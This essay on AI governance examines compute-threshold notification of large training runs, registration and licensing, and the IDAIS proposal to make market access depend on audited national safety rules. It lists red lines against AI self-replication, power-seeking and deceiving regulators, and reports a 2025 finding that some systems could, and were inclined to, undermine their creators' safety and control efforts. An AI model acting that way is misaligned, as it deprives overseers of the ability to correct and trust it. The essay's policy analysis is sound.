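# Notifying governments of large AI training runs and tying market access to audited safety standards

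## The two proposals and the terms they use

A government that wants to regulate the most capable AI systems faces two practical problems. It often does not know what companies inside its borders are building, and it has no authority over what companies elsewhere build. A proposal to address each problem has circulated since the early 2020s. The first would require developers to tell their government about any training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above a set size. The second would allow a country's AI products to be sold abroad only if an international audit confirms that the country enforces safety standards.

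The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes both proposals in one paragraph. Chinese and Western scientists wrote it in March 2024 after meeting in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang began in October 2023. The paragraph says that governments should immediately set up domestic registration for models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. It also says that national regulators should adopt requirements that match across the world, and that access to global markets should depend on whether a country's regulations meet those global standards, "as determined by an international audit".

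Auditors in this scheme would examine countries, so a company that followed all the rules could still lose its foreign customers because its government had not adopted them.

### Who signed, and what they wanted to prevent

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, counts 24 signatories, while the organisers' page, IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, marks 25 people as Beijing signatories. Thirteen of the 25 were from China, and the other twelve worked mainly in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. The signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize (Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton), as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who works on AI governance.

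Several of the Chinese signatories came from industry, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and Edward Tian Suning, chairman of China Broadband Capital and of AsiaInfo. Concordia AI noted that Zhang Peng and Li Hang had not voiced major concern about such risks before. It added that the statement is not binding and commits neither Zhipu nor ByteDance to any concrete measure. Nobody from a leading American AI company signed in Beijing, though Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next statement six months later. The scientists also took their text to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), though organisers tend to report such meetings favourably.

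The registration and the audits were means to an end. The signatories wanted to stop AI from crossing five "red lines", and they described the list as incomplete:

- An AI system should not be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless people have expressly agreed to it and helped. Building a new system that is at least as able counts as well.
- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
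- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross the other four lines.

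The line on power-seeking concerns what a system does, while the lines on self-copying, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system *could* do. This matters for enforcement because a model that has never attacked anyone would still breach the rule if it had the ability. A regulator cannot wait for an incident to find that out, so somebody has to test the model.

None of the five lines is yet a safety standard, if that means a written requirement precise enough for an outsider to check whether a developer has met it. It is unclear, for example, how much influence is "undue". The signatories recognized this gap. They asked for methods of testing the lines before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing them, and they put the burden of proof on developers.

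That schedule has probably slipped already. In July 2025, participants in a later dialogue in Shanghai wrote that some existing systems could undermine their creators' safety and control efforts and were inclined to do so, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's World AI Conference. The group met in London in April 2026 and judged that frontier systems can find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) contains the full statement. ("Frontier" means at or near the highest capability of the time, though laws define it in different ways.) On the signatories' own evidence, the lines on deception and cyberattacks needed working tests some time ago.

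### Why the two belong together

The Beijing statement contains no argument for pairing registration with a market condition, but one is not hard to supply.

Suppose a country requires notice and safety tests at home but does nothing about imports. Its own developers bear the cost of compliance, while foreign rivals sell to the same customers without it. Some domestic developers may consider moving, and legislators will hear about these problems. If the country and enough others also close their markets to AI from places without equivalent rules, foreign developers have a commercial reason to want regulation from their own governments, because without it they lose those customers.

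The market condition depends on registration just as much. To check whether a country enforces its rules, an auditor has to know which projects the rules apply to. If the government has no record of the large training runs on its territory, the auditor can check little beyond the text of the law.

The signatories went further and wrote that the market condition would end up "effectively preventing" the development and deployment of systems that breach the red lines. This seems too strong. A market condition takes away sales, so it puts little pressure on a developer that keeps its best model for internal use or a state that builds one for its armed forces. The pairing is better understood as a way of spreading regulation from country to country, which is a more modest but still useful aim.

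### Runs, FLOP, thresholds and audits

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly so that the model's output on many examples comes closer to what the developer wants. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

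FLOP measures an amount of work. The speed of a machine is a separate quantity, FLOP per second, and the two are related as distance is to kilometres per hour. Take a developer with 1,000 chips, each of which sustains 10^15 FLOP per second, and let them run for 100 days, or 8,640,000 seconds:

1,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 = 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP

A *threshold* is the level at which a legal duty begins. If the duty began at 10^25 FLOP, this developer would have no duty to the government on day 100 and would reach the threshold during day 116. Twice as many chips would reach it in half the time, but the law would treat the two runs the same because the threshold depends only on total FLOP.

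Legislators can also set a threshold in terms of capability (what the model can do) or spending. Before starting a run, a developer can estimate how much compute it will use, but nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it.

Training continues after the first large run. Developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. This later work is called post-training. The term "training run" is used here to include any computation that substantially develops an existing model.

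An *audit* is an outside party's check of whether someone meets a standard. A firm or agency can audit a developer against a safety standard, and an international body can audit a country to check whether it has adopted the standards and enforces them. A country that passes is a *certified country*. The Beijing market condition depends on audits of countries, though these would probably require some audits of companies too.

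### Notification, registration and licensing

Writers on AI policy often use these words loosely, and a good deal turns on the difference.

*Notification* is a duty to inform. For example, a developer writes to a ministry in February to say that it will start a training run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a named data centre in March, and it can start the run then whether or not the ministry has replied.

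*Registration* is a duty to enter a run or model in an official record, with or without conditions. In March 2024, a group of Chinese legal scholars led by Zhang Linghan published a draft national AI law that would require registration with conditions. According to Concordia AI, developers would register "critical AI systems" with the government and have them tested for safety and security every year. These include foundation models (large general-purpose models) above a scale of compute, parameters or usage that the draft did not specify.

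A *licence* is permission that a developer must obtain in advance. An earlier draft from scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences listed risky AI applications that would need such permission from a regulator. Zhang's group chose not to follow that draft. Both texts were scholars' suggestions, not law.

A register is a licensing system, whatever its name, if officials may refuse to register a model and nobody may sell an unregistered one. The Beijing proposal falls somewhere between notification and licensing. Its signatories wanted registration to give governments visibility into advanced AI and also "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Notification alone would provide the visibility, but governments would need further powers to restrict dangerous models, and the statement does not specify those powers.

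### What the other statements kept and dropped

The dialogues have produced five statements so far, and the two proposals have fared differently in them.

At Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, IDAIS (2023) recommended mandatory registration for the creation, sale or use of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. Read literally, that would cover anyone who used a sufficiently capable open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The registration clause in the Beijing text, five months later, omits sale and use but adds training runs and the option of a compute threshold. The Oxford signatories also asked governments to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits of frontier developers, but they attached no condition to market access.

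The market-access condition first appeared in Beijing in March 2024 and was weaker by September. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice, kept model registration and proposed an international body to ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including registration. Over time, this body "could" also set standards and verify that states enforce them. The statement gives market access as one example of an incentive that states might use. The provision for auditing national rules is slightly uncertain because the copy in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the magazine *Noema*, has "eventual auditing", while the other copy has only "auditing".

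In other respects Venice was more demanding. Its signatories suggested that, for models above certain capability levels, states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) before any further training or deployment, which would be a form of licensing. They also called for research into ways for one state to check another's "declarations of significant training runs", which suggests they did not think existing methods were good enough.

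The three calls from the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai were for safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines, and research into AI that is safe by design. They include neither proposal, but the organisers' summary on the IDAIS page mentions an international body to coordinate standards and verification, which any audit of countries would need.

The London statement of April 2026 deals with criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it contains neither proposal. The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact" to back this, rather than voluntary promises alone. The duty would begin when a model is nearly ready for release, after the training run is over. The signatories looked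 to the leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, to coordinate, and proposed no trade penalty for those who stay out.

The silence is weak evidence that the group has changed its position, because the Shanghai meeting was about deception and the London one about misuse, the signatories changed between meetings, and nobody has publicly withdrawn the Beijing paragraph. Still, the group has endorsed the market condition without qualification only once, while some form of registration appears in the Oxford, Beijing and Venice texts.

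Official interest seems to have followed the same pattern. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, wrote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that unofficial dialogues of this kind had informed later talks between governments. It listed compute thresholds, model registration and risk evaluation among their topics, but not market access. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* includes a remark by Ya-Qin Zhang that many governments, including China's, used the statements as a reference in making policy. Zhang is a founder of the series, so his claim deserves some caution.

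### Where things stand in December 2026

Part of the first proposal is now law in several jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, which have written compute thresholds into legislation. The duties that apply at these thresholds vary and often fall well short of requiring advance notice of a training run. More broadly, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that risk-management practices are starting to become legal requirements in a few regimes, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

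The second proposal has not been put into practice. No international body audits countries' AI rules, and no government makes market access depend on such an audit. Governments do accept its premise. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published on 10 November, states that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

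Governments have also not agreed on the red lines themselves. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, seeks an international agreement on clear and verifiable lines. Its signatories wanted governments to have them in place by the end of 2026 (CGTN 2025). With less than a month left before that deadline, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) presents global guardrails as a goal for Britain's G20 presidency that Britain cannot reach without the United States and China.

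## What should trigger a notice

The Beijing statement left open whether computing power or capability should trigger registration. Lawmakers have since tried both, and some have added the size of the developer. For advance notice to work, the developer must be able to tell before the run starts that the duty applies, and someone else must be able to check. The trigger should also cover the models that might be dangerous and few others, and most of the disagreement is about how to do this.

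### The case for training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the best trigger available. Developers plan large runs carefully because the chips are expensive, and they can get a good estimate of the total FLOP from the planned number of parameters and amount of data. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company can confirm the figure from its own records without seeing the model's design or training data. The trigger is also fairly hard to avoid, because using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model.

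A compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP also leaves out most universities and start-ups without any special exemption, at least until computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for the final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. They called their rental price optimistic and left out staff and earlier experiments, so real costs were higher.

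All this would be beside the point if compute had no connection with danger. The connection rests on *scaling laws*, formulas that researchers have fitted to the results of past training runs. A language model trains by predicting the next piece of a text, and researchers call its average error the loss. In the simplest scaling law, the error falls by a fixed proportion each time compute rises tenfold:

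log(error) = a + b × log(compute), where b is negative

If b were −0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. Fuller versions of the formula, which treat parameters and data separately, show that a developer who adds parameters without adding data gets smaller and smaller improvements from the extra compute.

Governments care about what a model can do, which is more loosely linked to training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, gives the example of arithmetic. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. But all-or-nothing results are often the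 ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

The last link, from capability to harm, depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that every link in this chain is imperfect. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and want to use it only as an initial filter.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute should select models for scrutiny but never decide whether a model is acceptable. They contrast compute thresholds with the limits other industries set on acceptable risk. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. A FLOP threshold sets no such limit on risk, and it may catch harmless models and miss harmful ones. They would therefore let tested capabilities trigger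 most safety measures, and use compute to trigger only scrutiny and a few precautions, such as tighter security.

A crude trigger is tolerable for a notice requirement because, if it wrongly catches a harmless model, the developer loses only the time it takes to file and perhaps to run some tests. A ban with the same error rate would be much harder to defend.

### How well compute predicts capability

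*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Much of its evidence is about small models that outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer roughly doubled in two years, from about 39% to 77%.

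These comparisons count parameters, which only partly determine training compute. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large model trained on little. The examples are also models behind the frontier, most of which a notification duty would not cover.

Her point about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws forecast loss fairly well, but nobody can predict how many FLOP it will take to train a model that can help build a weapon, and no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data. The model xTrimoPGLM used about six times that amount but did not appear more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

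Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. A filter only has to catch most of the dangerous models, so it doesn't need to mark the point where danger begins. This seems correct for notification, but the filter's usefulness then depends on how strongly training compute correlates with danger, and in 2024 there was little direct evidence on that.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a broad test called MMLU-Pro. Training compute explained about a third of the variation in performance across all the models, but 80–90% at the frontier. In the paper's fitted equation, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

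The frontier figure is the relevant one for a duty that applies to the largest runs, but it is less solid than it looks. It comes from breaking down the scores of two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate. (The main pattern survived when the researchers removed all such estimates.)

Training compute is a poor guide to capability for models behind the frontier. Even among models from the same developer, and after allowing for release dates, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. At that ratio, an efficient run of about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP could match an inefficient run of 10^25, though only the larger run would cross the EU's threshold.

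### Reasoning, inference and distillation

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These have since become the usual kind of frontier model and depend on two kinds of computation that the original scaling laws did not cover.

The first is reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10–20% of total compute and expected that share to rise. A law that counts post-training compute would still register this work, but compute would become a worse proxy for capability, because a FLOP spent on reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one spent on pre-training.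 *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the extra training that teaches a model to reason can take very little compute for what it achieves.

The other is *inference*, the computation a model performs each time somebody uses it. A model that writes 50,000 words of working instead of 500 uses roughly a hundred times as much computation on the question and may well give a better answer, but its training compute stays the same. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code all ignore inference. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length.

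That hundredfold saving is an illustration rather than a measurement, and extra inference can improve a model only so much. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) says a GPT-4-level model could probably not make good use of 100,000 times the inference compute, because the gains level off until researchers find ways to extend them. Still, the paper describes inference scaling as a serious challenge to thresholds, with no easy fix. If the law added inference to the total, a model's status would depend on how each customer used it, which nobody knows before training. The paper suggests a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26 FLOP. For both thresholds to matter, the lower one would have to apply only to some models, presumably those built for long reasoning, and legislators would have to define them.

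*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Capability rose roughly with the logarithm of training compute, as scaling laws would suggest. But two small reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, ranked above the much larger GPT-4.5 when run at their high-effort settings. By the study's average estimate of how capability grows with compute, o3-mini's lead was equivalent to slightly more than a threefold increase in training compute. That estimate is very uncertain, but the ranking makes it harder to justify identifying the most capable models by FLOP alone.

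Small models can also gain ability from large ones through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student needs little compute of its own because it learns from a model that has already been trained. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* warns that a student could come close to its teacher's ability while staying below 10^25 FLOP. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated how quickly compute needs are falling, because the teacher's compute could distort the estimate. That was sensible for their purpose, but a regulator has to account for these models.

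How much these gaps matter depends on what a government wants to find out. They are tolerable if it wants early warning of new capabilities, because a developer has to train the teacher model before anyone can train the student, and the teacher's training run would cross the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made a related argument when GPT-4 was a current model. It said that frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. The small reasoning models weaken that claim, but they came from OpenAI, which was already training some of the largest models in the world and would have been filing notices anyway.

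If the government instead wants to know everywhere a dangerous capability exists, compute will serve it badly, and increasingly so as methods improve.

### Testing for capability

A capability trigger would track the danger much more directly. It would cover o3-mini or a good student model and exempt a large model that turned out to be mediocre. But before the run, a developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. An official cannot check the forecast, and Hooker's evidence suggests that forecasts of particular abilities are often wrong.

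After training, outside evaluators can test a model if the developer gives them access, though how far to trust such tests is a separate problem. They also have to know which models to test. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raises this problem in discussing the EU's AI Act. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models formally depend on "high-impact capabilities" or on a decision by the European Commission, and training above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in this class. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because the EU's AI Office cannot examine every general-purpose model and needs some way to choose.

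Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer would have a reason not to look for one. The public currently relies heavily on developers to look for such abilities.

Some writers would accept these drawbacks. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues that the FLOP thresholds in American and European law have no strong technical basis and can place equally capable models under different rules. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on the capabilities that could cause the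 harms in question, and to update it regularly.

This is a good argument about which models should carry safety duties once they exist, but it is much less persuasive for notification. A developer about to start a run could not tell whether the resulting model would meet the definition, so the government would have to accept a guess or wait until training was over. Officials would still need some other trigger to learn that the run was happening.

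Hooker's alternative has a similar weakness. She would rank models each year on an index of several measures and give extra scrutiny to the top 5–10%. A government could base the cut-off on the previous year's models so that developers knew it in advance, but before training they would still know only the compute part of their own score.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and would consider a trigger based only on compute spending.

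A company knows its budget in advance, and accountants can check what it spent. There is some room for argument about which research counts, since the sample definition depends on whether the work aims at reasoning comparable to a person's. But once a company is covered, it is covered for everything, whether a new system came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or distillation, and whether or not it legally counts as a "new" model. The rules can also address dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a foreign government stealing a powerful training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

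A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that the tactic would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. They are more worried about dangerous developers who are behind the frontier and spend less, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate them.

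The problem may arise sooner than they suggest. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million per run, a company could rent the chips for about fourteen runs of 10^26 FLOP for less than $1 billion. Real projects cost much more than the final run, but a newcomer could plausibly train one very large model and stay well below the spending trigger. A compute threshold would cover that company on its first attempt. The spending trigger also covers some firms needlessly, such as one that spends $1 billion on many modest models.

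If the aim is to learn about particular runs, a spending trigger has a further problem, because it identifies the company but doesn't settle what the company must report or when. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest disclosure at regular intervals, with an extra report for any major decision likely to increase capability substantially. This avoids having to define a "run", but it lets the developer judge which decisions are major.

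### Combining triggers

Most existing laws use more than one trigger. Laws that cover a developer only if it meets every trigger ("and") spare more harmless developers, while laws that cover a developer if it meets any trigger ("or") miss fewer dangerous ones.

According to the Center for Data Innovation, California's strictest rules apply only to developers that have both trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have at least $500 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with a huge model and few customers therefore avoids them, although it may be as dangerous as an established company and have less experience. Revenue measures a developer's ability to bear a regulatory burden, but filing a notice is such a small burden that a revenue test hardly seems worth exempting these laboratories.

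Under the EU's law, a model can generally qualify for regulation through either its training compute or its capabilities. The Commission can designate a capable model that falls below 10^25 FLOP, so a strong student model can be regulated even if it took little compute to train. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Both exceptions depend on evidence about the model's capabilities, which is strongest after training ends.

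At first, New York's RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that clause with California's wording. A distillation clause has the advantage that a developer knows before training starts whether it intends to use another model's outputs. An official would find this harder to check, particularly if the other model belonged to someone else.

For advance notice of a run, compute is the best of the four triggers because it is the only one that attaches to a particular run and that an outsider can check beforehand. It should probably be combined with a duty on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid in which a developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP becomes subject to rules on all its risky activities. In a notification system based on this hybrid, a developer's first large run would put it on the government's list,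 and it would then also have to report its major reinforcement-learning and distillation projects, whatever their size. Officials would have learned about o3-mini under such a system, assuming that OpenAI had crossed the threshold with an earlier model.

Decisions about whether a model may be released or trained further should depend on its tested capability, for the reasons Koessler and colleagues give. Rules on security, staff vetting and internal governance suit a trigger based on the company, since they concern how the company is run.

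The hardest case is a developer that has never crossed any notification threshold and cheaply trains a student model on the outputs of someone else's open-weight model. Neither the hybrid trigger nor a spending trigger would require it to file a notice. Officials would probably learn of the student model only after its release, and only if somebody tested it.

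## Where to set the threshold and how to revise it

If compute triggers the notice, the rule needs a threshold. Those proposed since 2023 range from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, so the strictest would cover training runs 100,000 times smaller than the most lenient would. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects the earlier treaty proposals, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several later ones. One of these is a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of AI much smarter than people. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the laws.

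| FLOP | Who and when | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Regulation; above 10^24, only an international consortium may train | Proposed |
| 10^22 and 10^24 | Scher and colleagues (MIRI), November 2025 | Approval and monitoring above 10^22; a ban above 10^24 | Proposed |
| 10^23 | Bilge, by early 2025 | Only a joint international laboratory may train; a ban above 2.5 × 10^25 | Proposed |
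| 10^24 | Trager and others, 2023 | International standards, enforced by certified countries | Proposed |
| 10^25 | PauseAI, 2024 | Test results decide whether development or release may continue | Proposed |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks, risk assessment, incident reports | In force |
| 10^25 and 10^27 | Miotti and others, 2025; Aguirre, 2025 | A licence above 10^25; a ban above 10^27 | Proposed |
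| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10^26 | California, SB 53, 2025 | Published safety framework and incident reports, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Law |
| 10^26 | New York, RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Similar duties, with the same revenue test | Law |

The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI.

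### Why treaty proposals start lower than laws

Scholefield and colleagues noticed that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than laws do. This seems backwards at first, because a ban is a far heavier burden than a duty to report, and one would expect it to fall on fewer developers.

The thresholds differ mostly because they serve different purposes. Legislators wanted information about a few leading companies without burdening anyone else. MIRI bases its two levels on the fear that someone will build a superintelligent system, and on the fact that nobody knows how much compute that would take. It therefore set the ban threshold below models that it does not consider dangerous in this sense, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24).

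Treaty thresholds are also set lower to allow for delay. MIRI imagined that its agreement would take effect one or two years after publication, when developers would be able to do more with 10^24 FLOP. Politics is part of the reason that laws have higher thresholds. A reader of MIRI's explanation suggested that legislators had chosen theirs for political feasibility rather than from any analysis of safety, and MIRI largely agreed in its reply.

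The American order, for example, set its general threshold at 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed it in October 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4, the best-known frontier model at the time, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold was almost five times higher. According to Epoch AI, the first known model above the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, which came out in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order.

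The gap between treaties and laws has since narrowed. Andrea Miotti and Tolga Bilge, who had separately suggested thresholds of 10^21 and 10^23, later worked together on a plan that would require a licence above 10^25 and ban training only above 10^27. The licensing threshold is the same as the EU's.

### Choosing a number

To derive a threshold, a regulator could start with the compute at which serious harm first becomes plausible. Scaling laws cannot provide that figure, partly because, as MIRI points out, they assume fixed training methods and data, so the regulator has to work from existing models.

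Claude Opus 4's training compute is a reasonable starting point for the threshold. When Anthropic released the model in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Epoch AI estimates that training used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, but labels the estimate speculative. This puts the starting threshold at roughly 10^26 FLOP.

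The regulator then needs to set the threshold below the estimate, because the estimate may be wrong and a more skilful developer might have got the same result with less compute. The estimate could be off by a multiple, so the regulator should divide it by a safety factor. A factor of ten gives a threshold of 10^25.

Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 in mid-2025 would have required filings for about ten times as many models. Epoch AI knew of 33 models at or above 10^25 then, from 12 developers. At about the same time, its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number above 10^23 at 324 or more.

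Whether the lower threshold is worth it depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each notice costs $100,000 to prepare and read. The 290 or so extra notices would then cost $29 million. If an undetected dangerous run would do $10 billion of damage, the lower threshold pays for itself once it raises the chance of preventing that damage by 0.3 percentage points. If the rule instead required a licence costing $5 million per model, the same change would cost $1.45 billion and would have to raise the chance by 14.5 percentage points.

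So a law can reasonably require notice at a lower threshold than a licence, and using a single threshold for every duty is probably a mistake. But the threshold for notice can also be too low. MIRI chose 10^22 for its lower level partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident.

#### Is any number arbitrary?

Hooker fairly complains that no government has justified a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Any threshold will also separate models that hardly differ. The EU's presumption covers a run of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP but not one of 9.9 × 10^24, although nobody could tell the two models apart by using them. Speed limits and voting ages have the same defect, and it matters little when developers just above the threshold only have to fill in a form.

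The missing justification is a more serious problem, because later officials won't know how to revise the number without knowing why it was chosen. If California's law uses 10^26 to cover only the few largest training runs, the threshold should go up as runs get larger. If the purpose is to cover models with certain abilities, it should go down as methods improve and those abilities take less compute to reach. A legislature could avoid this problem by writing the reason into the law beside the number.

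### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP that had all appeared since March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Only two, Grok-3 (about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) and Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

These counts are uncertain. Epoch AI considers only nine of the 33 estimates highly precise. When a company had published too little, the researchers often worked backwards from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tested it on models with known compute. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less, so a modest error could take any of them off the list, and another 22 models might belong on it. A government that received notices would not have to rely on such estimates.

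*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the interval is 45 to 148. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew by roughly 14 a year between March 2023 and June 2025. At that rate it would reach only about 83 by the end of 2028, so the forecast depends on growth speeding up.

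The number of models above the threshold may well grow quickly, as it has at a lower threshold. Epoch AI counted only two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but more than 40 released in 2023 alone.

The forecasts for 10^26 look less secure. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median projection for 2030 was 235. The start of 2027 is now a few weeks away, and the latest evidence favours the lower figures. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. This is one company's account of its own models, but the forecasters would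 have expected Anthropic to be well above 10^26.

#### The complaint that 10^25 catches too many

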